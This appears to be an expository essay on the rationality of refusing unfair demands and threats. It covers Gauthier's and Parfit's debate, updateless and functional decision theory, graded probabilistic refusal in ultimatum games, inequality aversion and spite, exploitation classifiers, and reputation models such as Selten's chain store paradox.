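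Gauthier also found it strange to call an agent irrational for following through on a rational intention when nothing inside the agent had changed. Kroon (1996) points out in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that this appeal to the agent's integrity can also count against Gauthier's view, because a person who otherwise rejects vicious and useless acts has to depart from her usual character to form the intention. Kroon thinks that a fully rational agent can form and keep such an intention while knowing that carrying it out would be irrational, whereas Kavka thought that only an agent with some defect of reason or character could.

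### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* gives a counterexample about refusing a threat. Two people are alone on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb, who means to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to set it off. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. He becomes one, and since the bomber can see the change, the threat-ignorer can reasonably expect no more threats.

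Then, by bad luck, the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless the man hands over a coconut. If acting on a rationally acquired disposition is always rational, the man should keep the coconut and die.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later required that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The threat-ignorer no longer has such a reason once the bomber has made a fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then changed the story. Suppose the man would already have died if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that turned out to be fatal. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better by giving him extra years, so on Gauthier's revised view he should again let himself be killed. In Parfit's last version, a rescue party has just landed on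 the beach, so the man would not be dying to escape slavery and need only give up a coconut to be free within the hour.

Gauthier could avoid this problem by requiring that the disposition still be useful when the person acts on it. Parfit thinks Gauthier would then have to give up the conclusion he cared about most, that it is rational to keep promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are making an agreement. But once the other side has done its part, someone who could break the agreement quickly and in secret would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

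Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Gauthier argues that one can't accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the threat-ignorer's disposition protects him because the bomber knows about it. Actually refusing doesn't protect him, so it is an unwelcome side effect of the policy. If he can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse him from some criticism, but it doesn't make his refusal rational.

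In another of Parfit's cases, borrowed from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, which is clearly rational because threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that this behaviour is useful because it shows the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then added that the robber has already watched the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it would still be rational, because it comes from a disposition that the man is better off having.

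These cases seem to refute premise 4 as it stands. They don't affect premises 1 and 2, but they create a problem for anyone who accepts Parfit's conclusion. A responder that believes it should give in when threatened, and can do so, isn't a refuser, and a proposer that can read it will demand 8. To benefit from refusing, the responder needs a habit, an emotion or a mechanism that, like the drug, it can't override when threatened.

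### What Gauthier changed in 1994

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) keeps his defence of promises (which he calls assurances) but gives up much of his defence of threats. He explains the difference with two stories about farmers.

In the first example, a farmer needs his neighbour's help with the harvest next week, and she will need his a week later. She will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will return the favour. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, he gains nothing by keeping his word. Even so, getting her help and returning it leaves him better off than harvesting alone, as he would have had to do without giving the assurance.

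In the second, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer further along it decides to stop contributing, since the nearer one will have to maintain most of it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no lane. That is worse for him than maintaining the lane alone, which is what he would have done if he had never made the threat.

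The new test is whether acting on a commitment leaves the agent better off than it would have been with no commitment at all.

| | Gauthier in 1984 | Gauthier in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational to make a commitment if** | making it has the best expected result | the agent expects to gain from it even after acting on it |
| **Rational to act on it if** | it was rational to make, and things are as foreseen | the agent still does better than with no commitment |
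| **Returning the neighbour's help** | rational | rational |
| **Carrying out a single failed threat** | rational | irrational |

Gauthier changed his mind because the failure of a threat gives the person who made it new information. The farmer made the threat believing it was his best course, and he now knows it wasn't, even if the belief was reasonable at the time. A farmer whose neighbour has just helped him has no such reason to change his belief, because his assurance worked as he hoped.

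The new test also rules out some assurances. Gauthier imagines that returning help will be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, against 5 for harvesting alone. The average is 6.4, so he does better on average by making the promise and keeping it. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the new test he shouldn't keep it. The neighbour can work this out. She gets 10 if he returns her help, nothing if he doesn't and 9 if she harvests alone. A promise he would keep only 80% of the time is worth 8 to her, so she refuses, and both lose a worthwhile deal.

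To soften this result, Gauthier applied the test to whole policies. A firm that always retaliates against competitors who cut prices may lose by retaliating on a particular occasion, even after counting the benefit to its reputation. But if the policy leaves the firm better off than it would be without one, it is rational to retaliate on that occasion too. He still excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, which would do the agent more harm if carried out than the whole policy could ever do good. A rational agent could never sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it was to fail.

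All these agents *make* threats. Gauthier says only two things about those who receive them: that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might have no place among fully rational people. His test can also apply to refusals, where it gives different results for a single resolution to refuse and a policy of refusing.

Suppose a responder resolves, for one encounter only, to refuse anything below 5, and the proposer demands 8, leaving 2. Without the resolution, the responder would have accepted the 2. If it now refuses, it gets 0. Like ruining the lane, refusing fails the test because the resolution benefits the responder only if it never has to act on it. A rational agent can't sincerely intend to do what it knows it will have no reason to do, so a rational responder can't form the resolution either.

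Suppose the responder has a policy that covers ten encounters. The proposers never hear about one another, but each can see the policy. Seven ask for 5 and three demand 8 anyway. The responder gets 35 units under the policy and would have got 20 by always conceding, so refusing all three greedy demands passes the test. If six proposers demanded 8, refusing them would fail the test, because the responder would get only 20 units, no more than by conceding.

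The revision allows an agent to refuse at a loss if the loss is smaller than what the agent has gained from the policy. In the original island story, the threat-ignorer could hand over the coconut, since he would lose more by dying than he had gained from the policy. But in the version where the disposition had already saved his life years ago, the revision still implies that he should let the bomb go off, because dying today counts as a gain compared with having died then.

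### Changing what the agent wants

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) argues that both of Gauthier's theories fail because they leave the agent's desires unchanged. The farmer wants a good harvest both before and after his neighbour helps him. Once she has helped, he best serves that desire by intending to break his word. Vorobej had made this point about retaliation, and MacIntosh extends it to assurances, calling it the reversion problem. If he is right, even the half of the theory that Gauthier kept in 1994 reduces to judging each act by its consequences.

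His own solution is for the agent to change its preferences. The country wants as little harm as possible, and that desire gives it a good reason to start making an exception for harm it has to inflict to carry out a threat that was likely to prevent an attack. Once it has the new preference, it can sincerely intend to retaliate, because retaliating would give it what it now wants. It also has no reason to revert after the attack, since reverting would frustrate the new preference.

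The responder in the running example could do the same by coming to dislike unfair deals. If the unfairness of accepting 2 from a greedy proposer feels as bad as losing 3 units, the deal is worth −1 to the responder and refusing is worth 0. The dislike of inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's formula works this way. A person who feels it strongly enough prefers to refuse a share of 2, even though refusing means giving up money.

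MacIntosh also claims that a fully rational agent wouldn't need a drug or a hypnotist to change its preferences. People usually come to want to do something once they see that it would get them what they want. In the same way, he argues, a rational agent's preferences would adjust by themselves once it saw that different ones would serve it better. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Someone who comes to want the means to an end still has the same end, whereas the threatened country must come to want something contrary to its old desires. Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote. If someone gives himself a desire to retaliate, retaliating will satisfy that desire, but it may still conflict with everything else he wants, and then it is rational only in a minimal sense.

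The weaker claim, that an agent with such preferences can refuse without making a mistake by its own standards, is easier to accept. It is also consistent with Parfit's conclusion, as long as we recognize that the responder may lose by its original standards. MacIntosh admits that the agent takes this risk when it changes its preferences, but says it no longer minds afterwards.

The new preference is also limited, because it is a desire to retaliate only against opponents whom the threat had made less likely to attack. If the country discovers that this enemy could never have been deterred, the preference gives it no reason to retaliate. By the same logic, a responder would refuse a proposer who could have been deterred by the prospect of refusal, but would take the 2 from a proposer who was always going to demand 8.

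### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Two newer decision theories recommend refusal without requiring the agent to acquire a disposition or new desires. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan covering every situation it might meet. It picks the plan it would have expected to do best before learning which situation it was in, and then sticks to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. It counts the effects of that answer everywhere the procedure runs, including in the mind or computer of someone predicting what the agent will do.

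Suppose a proposer predicts the responder's answer by running an accurate model of it. If the responder's procedure leads it to accept 2, the model predicts this and the proposer demands 8. If the procedure leads it to refuse 2, the model predicts the refusal and the proposer asks for 5. The responder therefore gets 5 by refusing and 2 by accepting. If the model is right only some of the time, the calculation is the same as for dispositions, and refusing is the better plan when the prediction is right more than 62.5% of the time.

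A defender can argue that such reasoning still applies after the proposer demands 8, even if it seems too late, because the responder is choosing one answer for every case in which it might face this demand. Those cases include the one where the proposer is only modeling the responder, and the answer in that case determines whether the proposer actually demands 8.

The reversion problem doesn't arise for an updateless agent, because it never re-evaluates its plan after a threat is made. But it must therefore accept the conclusion that Parfit thought absurd. If the bomber was unlikely enough to lapse, the best plan beforehand was to ignore every threat, and the castaway who follows that plan dies because he won't give up the coconut. If his plan instead made an exception for days when a rescue party is in sight, a bomber who could read the plan would only have to wait for such a day to make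 his threat.

Both theories recommend refusing only if the proposer's behaviour depends on what this responder would do. If the proposer knows only that most people give in, one responder's plan will barely affect its demand. Critics press this objection hardest when the proposer has already committed. Suppose it locked in a demand for 8 last week without considering who would receive it. No answer the responder gives now could have made the demand smaller, so the responder can only choose between 2 and nothing. Even functional decision theory then favours taking the 2, provided the proposer's commitment did not depend on how responders decide.

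Suppose a fraction p of proposers have locked in a demand for 8, and the rest predict the responder perfectly and demand the most the responder would accept, up to 8.

| Responder's plan | Average | If p = 0.3 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every demand for 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse every demand for 8 | 5 − 5p | 3.5 | 0 |
| Refuse, except when the proposer is already committed | 5 − 3p | 4.1 | 2 |

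If p is fixed, the selective plan is the best of the three, or ties for best when every proposer has committed. Refusing everyone beats accepting everyone as long as p is below 0.6. But perfect predictors never demand 8 from a responder that refuses everyone, so any demand for 8 it receives must come from a committed proposer. An agent that uses this information takes the 2, while an updateless agent that has settled on refusing everyone turns it down.

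Defenders of blanket refusal deny that p is fixed. They argue that proposers lock in greedy demands because they expect to profit from them, and the selective plan guarantees that they will. The plan therefore gives every proposer a reason to stop predicting and commit, which drives p towards 1 and the responder's average down to 2. On this view, even a proposer that committed before it knew whom it would meet was relying on a prediction about responders in general, and refusal would have proved that prediction wrong. Critics can answer that one responder's choice has little influence on what proposers expect, unless many responders decide the same way and proposers know it. The disagreement is therefore partly factual. It depends on why this proposer committed and whether it would have held back if it had expected responders to refuse.

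## How can a rule for answering unfair demands be written down?

An agent that refuses unfair demands needs a rule that covers a demand for 6, or for 5.01, as well as a demand for 8, and that also covers proposers who have made an honest mistake. The rule can state the answer to every possible offer. It can also give the agent preferences, or a constraint on its choices, that determine the answers.

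### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule is to accept 5 or more and refuse anything less, so a demand for 8 leaves both sides with nothing.

This rule is easy to announce and check, since a responder that takes 2 even once isn't following it. But it treats small and large unfairness alike. If the proposer sincerely believes that 4.9 is the responder's fair share, the responder refuses, and the two together lose 10 units over a disagreement about 0.1. Yudkowsky rejects the threshold for this reason, but he also rejects accepting every offer slightly below 5, because a proposer that could predict this would always offer slightly less than 5.

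### Refusing some of the time

His solution is graded refusal, which means accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough that making it does not pay. The responder accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, the responder would accept an offer of 2 out of 10 five times in eight. The proposer keeps 8 if the offer is accepted, so it would average 8 × 5/8 = 5, the same as it would get from a fair offer. The exponent lowers the chance of acceptance from 62.5% to 62.2%, so the proposer averages slightly less than 5.

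| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 55.2% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

When a proposer is greedy, the responder bears almost all of the loss, but the rule still removes the proposer's reason to be greedy. If the proposer demands 8 anyway, the responder averages 1.24, compared with 2 from conceding and 0 from a fixed threshold.

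Yudkowsky also explains the rule in a story about children dividing 12 sweets, which Samin (2024) quotes in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. A fair split is 6:6. A child offered 5 in a 7:5 split should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the other child averages slightly less than 6. The exponent of 1.01 gives a probability of 85.6% and an average of 5.99. For an 8:4 split, the probability should be a little further below 6/8. The children don't take a refusal as an insult, because they know the other child may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

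The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. Graded refusal achieves this on average by randomly rejecting some unfair offers, even though the greedy proposer does better than under a fair bargain each time the responder accepts one.

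### What the exponent does

With an exponent of k, a proposer that offers q gets 5 × (5/(10 − q))^(k − 1) on average. If k is 0, the responder accepts everything. If k is 1, the proposer gets 5 on average whatever it offers, so it has no reason to be fair. As k grows, the chance of accepting any unfair offer shrinks towards zero, and graded refusal approaches the fixed threshold. An exponent of 1.01 is therefore close to the most lenient setting that still makes a fair offer the proposer's best choice.

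It may be too lenient. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal pointed out that some agents slightly prefer others to do badly, and that a proposer like that will make greedy demands whenever it loses nothing by doing so. At 1.01, demanding 8 lowers the proposer's average payoff by only 0.02, so a proposer willing to lose 0.01 units to take 1 from the responder will make the demand. A selfish proposer will make it too if it can't tell responders apart and one in a hundred accepts every demand.

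People are much less lenient. In experimental results that Yudkowsky reproduces, responders accepted 79% of offers of 4, 45% of offers of 3 and 27% of offers of 2. To match those rates, the exponent would need to be about 1.3 for offers of 4, 2.4 for offers of 3 and 2.8 for offers of 2. He suggests that people accept just often enough for a greedy proposer to get, on average, roughly the amount it offered them, and that such harshness may make sense when some other responders accept unfair offers too easily.

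One of Samin's readers proposed a simpler schedule, which accepts an offer with a probability equal to the share offered. It also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but it preserves far fewer deals than graded refusal. It accepts an offer of 2 only 20% of the time and, taken literally, rejects half of all fair offers.

### Disliking inequality

A responder may also refuse because of what it wants. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for someone who dislikes inequality, which the evidence on human refusals introduced in part, has a second term for being ahead. For two players it is

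own share − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

where at most one of the two amounts is above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. As before, anyone with α above ⅓ refuses an offer of 2.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. They put the average α at 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. A responder with the average α would value a share of 2 at −0.8 and refuse it. But α varies a lot around this average, and most of the American students described earlier accepted 2.

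This responder turns down 2 but would accept anything above 2.4. Fehr and Schmidt show that a selfish proposer that knows the responder's α will offer just the least it will take, so here the proposer would keep about 7.6. The responder would need an α of 2 to get an offer of 4, and no value of α would get it the full 5 from such a proposer. So a dislike of inequality can account for refusing 2 and still protect the responder much less well than a threshold or graded refusal does. (A proposer with β above 0.5 would offer half without any pressure.)

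If the proposer doesn't know α, the chance that a responder accepts a share s of the total is the proportion of responders whose α is below s/(1 − 2s). That limit is ⅓ for an offer of 2 out of 10, and 2 for an offer of 4 out of 10. A group of responders who each have a fixed minimum therefore produces a smooth acceptance curve, as would a group who randomise. The human figures above are hard to interpret because they could have arisen without anyone randomising.

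### Spite

A spiteful agent simply wants the other side to have less. We can write its satisfaction as

own share − σ × other's share

Accepting 2 is then worth 2 − 8σ, so the responder refuses if σ is above ¼. When the responder is behind, as here, and σ is below 1, spite leads to exactly the same choices as a dislike of inequality with α = σ/(1 − σ).

Dislike of inequality and spite lead to different choices once the two sides are level. Suppose the responder has refused, so both have nothing, and it can now give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the proposer's. A responder that dislikes inequality has no reason to do this, because it would lose 1 and create a gap of 2. A spiteful responder with σ above ⅓ will do it, even to a proposer that has just offered a fair 5, because its formula doesn't include what the proposer did.

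This makes spite a poor basis for defending fair shares. A responder with σ of ⅓ or less leaves fair proposers alone at that price, but it accepts any offer above 2.5. At σ = 1 the minimum rises to 5, and a responder with σ above 1 refuses even splits.

Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which in their formula means a negative β. Their model leaves such people out because including them would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments it covers. But this preference would matter to anyone designing an agent. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who refuse low offers are no more generous or trustworthy in other games. This fits spite at least as well as a taste for equality, although a concern for status would also explain it.

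People disagree about whether fairness should be one of an agent's preferences. In a discussion of *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, one commenter was torn. If Alice alone decides on a division and Bob can't punish her, it still seems that she should consider what is fair to him, which suggests that fairness is part of what she should want. But then she would also have to spend her daily life doing favours for strangers who could never affect her. Graded refusal avoids the question because it can be used by an entirely selfish agent, one that would happily keep 9 if the other side let it.

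### A constraint against being exploited

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested starting with an ordinary agent that maximises its own expected payoff and adding a constraint. The agent runs a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on each action it considers to judge whether it would be exploited as a result, and rejects the action if the score is too high. Alternatively, the agent could count being exploited as an enormous loss. Kokotajlo suspects the two designs are equivalent but isn't sure.

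Penalizing exploitation and ruling out actions that are likely to be exploitative can lead to different choices when the classifier is uncertain. Suppose exploitation counts as a loss of 1,000 and the classifier assigns a 1% chance that a fair offer of 5 is exploitative. The expected penalty is 10, so accepting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and the agent refuses the fair offer. An agent that only rules out actions the classifier scores above, say, 50% accepts it.

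How the agent answers a demand for 8 depends on what the classifier checks. If it only compares the offer with 5, it works the same way as the threshold rule. But it could also check whether the proposer had any choice. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that most people accept 2 from a proposer that had no other option, and a good classifier could allow such offers too. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for proposers whom the rules prevent from offering more than 2, since refusing them deters nobody. His formula doesn't include this exception, so the responder would first have to decide whether the formula applies.

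Kokotajlo worries about adversarial cases, meaning deals that should count as exploitation but that the classifier passes. For example, a proposer could ask for an even split plus a "handling fee" of 3. People seem to have this weakness too, since responders in the chip-sorting game put up with unfair divisions that they had to calculate to notice. A more capable opponent could run a copy of the agent and try out deals until the classifier passed one. Kokotajlo suggests having the classifier count any deal found this way as exploitation. That only helps if the agent knows that someone has a copy, and he thinks an agent facing a far more intelligent opponent will probably lose anyway.

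He also worries that a constraint broad enough to stop every trick may block good deals. He suggests letting the agent revise the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, while still applying the classifier to that reasoning so that nobody can talk the agent into adding a loophole.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) offers a more exact version of such a constraint. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The players choose an outcome that is in everyone's fair set, and that they can't improve for one player without leaving those sets or making another player worse off. In the 10-unit example, suppose each player's fair set contains every outcome in which the other gets no more than it does. The two sets then overlap only where the shares are equal, and the best of those outcomes is 5 each. The method requires every player to always have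 a response that keeps the outcome in its own fair set, whatever the others do. Refusing is such a response here, because it leaves both with nothing. However, a fair set protects only its own player from exploitation, so it can include outcomes in which that player exploits the other by taking 9.

### What the rules cost

The table compares the rules on an offer of 2 from a greedy proposer and an offer of 4 from a proposer who honestly believes that 4 is fair.

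| Rule | Answer to an offer of 2 | What the responder must know | Destroyed by an honest offer of 4 | Does it retaliate as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Refuses | Its fair share | 10 | No |
| Graded refusal | Accepts 62% of the time | What the proposer gains from this deal and from a fair one | 1.7 on average | No |
| Inequality aversion, α = 0.467 | Refuses | Both payoffs | 0 | Not after refusing |
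| Spite, σ = 0.3 | Refuses | Both payoffs | 0 | If 1 unit destroys more than 3.3 |
| Exploitation classifier | Refuses if it detects exploitation | Possibly the proposer's options and motives | 0 if it recognises the mistake, otherwise 10 | Not as described |

The two sets of preferences handle the honest mistake best, but only because they let proposers take far more than half. Among the rules that hold out for 5, graded refusal does much better than the threshold.

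The other side's payoff is hard to know outside the laboratory. The used car from the beginning is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a fair deal would give each side $1,500. A buyer who offers $5,300 would keep $2,700 of the gain, and a seller using graded refusal accepts a little under 56% of the time. If the buyer convinces the seller that the car is worth only $6,000 to him, the seller thinks the buyer would keep $700 when $500 was fair, and accepts about 71% of the time. The buyer then really averages about $1,900, more than the $1,500 he would get from a fair deal. A threshold has the same flaw, because the seller would set it using the same false estimate.

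Graded refusal involves only refusing, but a responder could retaliate for the same purpose. It could concede the 8 and then give up 1 of its own units to destroy 3 of the proposer's, leaving the proposer with 5 and itself with 1, slightly less than the 1.24 it averages under graded refusal. If each unit given up could destroy 4 or more, retaliation would leave the responder better off than graded refusal. Retaliation would also be harder to pass off as a mere disagreement about what is fair.

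### From unfair splits to threats

Samin extends graded refusal to threats to do harm. The target works out how well the threatener would have done without making the threat, then gives in just rarely enough that the threatener averages less than that. If the threatener would get F in a fair outcome, W when the target gives in and L when it has to carry out the threat, the target should give in with a probability slightly below

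(F − L) / (W − L)

With the 10 units, F is 5, W is 8 and L is 0, so this gives 5/8 as before.

Samin works through a game of Chicken. If neither driver swerves, each loses 100. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The drivers could instead toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average, so he treats 2 as fair. If one driver commits to going straight, the formula gives 102/105, and the other driver, the target, swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the coin toss would give. The target averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

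This example suits the rule because carrying out the threat would be ruinous for the driver who makes it, so a small chance of refusal is enough to deter him. Most threateners would lose less by carrying out their threats. Suppose a kidnapper wants 100, would lose 20 by harming the hostage, and would have gained nothing without the kidnapping. Under the rule, the family may pay at most one time in six. If harming the hostage would lose him only 1, they may pay about one time in a hundred. When the kidnapper has so little to lose, the family must refuse almost every time, and they suffer nearly all of the harm if he carries out the threat.

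If the threatener would do at least as well by carrying out the threat as in the fair outcome, no refusal rate can make the threat unprofitable. If the threatener would prefer to carry it out, the threat is a warning in Parfit's sense. One reader of Samin's post gives the example of a bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage. Refusing to pay some of the time wouldn't deter the bank, and you would lose the house.

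The target of a threat often doesn't know what the threatener stands to gain or lose. Samin advises such a target not to give in at all, unless it knows enough to choose a probability of giving in that is sure to make the threat unprofitable. A reader objected that a driver knows nothing about the payoffs of a boulder rolling towards the car, but should still swerve. Samin replied that a natural boulder isn't a threat, since nobody sent it in the hope that the driver would swerve. If someone did send it for that reason, the driver should treat it as a threat.

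That answer requires the target to know where the boulder came from, and a clever threatener will try to hide its origin. Another reader gives the example of a company that leaves complaints to staff who have no power to offer anything. The customer seems to have no way to change the outcome, but the company chose to arrange it that way. One can reply that the customer should respond to that choice, but customers can't always tell a deliberate policy from an ordinary staff shortage. No one has derived these answers from a formal decision theory, and Yudkowsky calls his version an informal suggestion.

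Graded refusal also needs changing when the threatener can try again. Suppose a proposer demands 8 and, if the responder refuses, offers a fair 5. The proposer gets 8 in 62% of cases and 5 in the rest, for an average of 6.9, and the responder averages 3.1. Samin and his readers discuss having the responder turn down all opening offers, explain its policy, and make clear that any refusal decided by dice will be final. But a proposer may have a good reason to come back, such as discovering that its other options are worse than it thought. The responder loses those deals if it refuses to reopen talks, but being willing to reopen them encourages proposers to try an unfair demand first.

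### When the proposer doesn't know the rule

All of this assumes that the proposer knows how often the responder will refuse. A critic commenting on *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that players in the usual ultimatum game meet once, don't talk and know little about each other. The critic adds that a graded schedule can't bring better offers than a threshold, and that it gives an overconfident proposer an excuse to risk an unfair offer.

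A responder that proposers find hard to read loses less with graded refusal than with a threshold. In the earlier calculation about dispositions, a responder that always refused did better than a conceder only if proposers judged correctly more than 62.5% of the time. With graded refusal, the figure falls to about 56%, because the responder still averages 1.24 when the proposer misjudges it.

But a proposer can't easily learn the schedule from experience. At an exponent of 1.01, demanding 8 earns it 0.02 less on average than being fair, but each demand brings either 8 or nothing. The proposer would have to make the demand about 110,000 times before the shortfall was twice the standard error and so clearly distinguishable from luck. People may be slow to learn even simpler lessons in this game. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) take up an earlier argument by Brenner and Vriend that we shouldn't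 expect proposers to learn to make the offer that standard theory predicts.

The responder can publish its schedule instead. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how the head of a risk analytics team did this before a yearly performance review. The employee told the boss that the chance of staying was 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. The boss never saw the roll and turned down an offer to make it verifiable, so the boss had to trust the employee to follow the schedule. One commenter warned that in a workplace less used to thinking in probabilities, the same announcement could do lasting damage to the employee's reputation.

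If the proposer can't read the schedule and has no reason to believe an announcement, the responder can use a higher exponent. At an exponent of 2, a demand for 8 brings the proposer only 3.1 on average, and the loss would become clear after about 17 attempts. But an honest offer of 4 then results in 3.1 units being destroyed on average, instead of 1.7.

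## When does a record of refusing deter later demands?

A responder can gain more from refusing an offer than it loses if the refusal leads later proposers to demand less. It then needs no special disposition to turn down a share of 2, as long as it cares enough about future bargains and later proposers know that it refused.

### The price of one concession

Suppose the responder divides 10 units again and again, with proposers who know its record. If it concedes once, they expect it to concede again and demand 8 ever after. If it refuses once, they ask for 5 from then on. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received in the next encounter. (It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next encounter.) Conceding is worth

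2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

and refusing is worth

0 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5δ/(1 − δ)

So refusing is the better choice when 5δ is more than 2, or δ is above 0.4. Even a fairly impatient responder that values the next encounter half as much as this one (δ = 0.5) should refuse.

The responder needs more patience if proposers are harder to convince. If it has to refuse n times before they start asking for 5, refusing is worthwhile only when 5δⁿ is more than 2. The discount factor δ has to be above 0.63 for two refusals, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten.

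The expectations in this example are self-fulfilling. A proposer who expects the responder to refuse a demand for 8 does best to ask for 5, and a responder who would ruin its record by conceding does best to refuse. But other expectations can be self-fulfilling too. If proposers ignore the record and always demand 8, refusing achieves nothing and the responder should take the 2. A responder could also gain from a reputation for greed. If turning down an offer of 5 once got it 9 in every later encounter, it would come out ahead whenever δ was above 5/9, or about 0.56. Repetition can therefore give a patient agent a reason to refuse, but it doesn't explain why the agent should refuse demands above 5 in particular.

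### Twenty towns

This reasoning works only if there is always a chance of another encounter. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described how it fails when everyone knows which encounter is the last. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market peacefully and 0 by starting a price war. Likewise, the responder gets 5 from a fair split, 2 from conceding and 0 from refusing.

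Fighting the early entrants seems sensible. The chain earns 40 if it shares the market in every town. If one price war scared off the other 19 competitors, it would earn 95. Even if it had to fight eleven price wars, it would earn 45 as long as the last nine competitors stayed away.

But in the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. In the 19th town, everyone knows that the chain will share in the 20th whatever happens now, so a price war would cost 2 and gain nothing. The chain therefore shares there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain ends up with 40.

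Selten wrote of a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought explaining how people really behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

### A small doubt about the responder

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the known last round and the rational players but assumed that the competitors see a slight chance that the chain is a type that always fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) made the same change in a study of predatory pricing, which sceptics had thought would cost the predator too much to be worth trying.

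Suppose each proposer asks for either 5 or 8 of the 10 units, and a few stubborn responders always refuse 8. As before, demanding 8 gets the proposer more on average than asking for 5 only if the chance of a refusal is below 37.5%. In the last encounter, an ordinary responder concedes, so the proposer will ask for 5 only if it thinks the responder is at least 37.5% likely to be stubborn.

Now suppose two encounters remain, and the proposer thinks there is a 20% chance that the responder is stubborn. An ordinary responder facing a demand for 8 refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the last proposer's estimate to exactly 37.5%. If it always refused, the last proposer would learn nothing from a refusal and would still demand 8, so the responder would gain nothing by refusing. But it would gain by refusing if ordinary responders never did, because a single refusal would then prove that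 it was stubborn and bring a fair offer. To raise the estimate from 20% to 37.5%, stubborn and ordinary responders together must refuse 0.2/0.375 = 53% of the time.

A 53% chance of refusal is more than enough to deter the proposer with two encounters left, so it asks for 5. The same 20% chance of stubbornness would not have deterred it in the last encounter. The break-even chance of stubbornness is 37.5% with one encounter left and 0.375², or about 14%, with two. Each extra encounter multiplies it by 0.375 again, so in a long series even a very small chance of stubbornness deters the proposer.

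| Chance that the responder is stubborn | Proposers ask for 5 as long as | Fair demands in a series of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 or more encounters remain | The first 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 or more remain | The first 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 or more remain | The first 6 |

In a series of 100 encounters, a doubt of one in a million would keep the first 86 proposers fair. The ordinary responder hardly ever has to refuse, because nobody tests it until near the end. If somebody did demand 8 early on, it would refuse, since conceding would show that it was ordinary and bring demands for 8 in every remaining encounter. (None of this justifies refusing a stranger whom nobody else will hear from, which was the hard case for the philosophers.)

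The result depends on which kind of stubbornness proposers think is possible. If they thought the responder might always hold out for 9, an ordinary responder could profit by imitating that behavior instead. The result also depends on the assumption that a few stubborn agents exist. If rational agents have to choose whether to bind themselves, and others sometimes misread the choice, a reputation for refusing can stop deterring demands and the paradox returns.

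### Precedents

In these models, one side has a record and the other side reads it. But in many relationships, such as those between business partners, both sides can make demands and each deal becomes the starting point for the next. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies a game of this kind, in which two players divide a new good, say 10 units, in every period. Each player either stays flexible or accepts a small loss to commit to a demand of between 5 and 10 units. A union leader might commit by publicly promising to resign unless wages rise by half.

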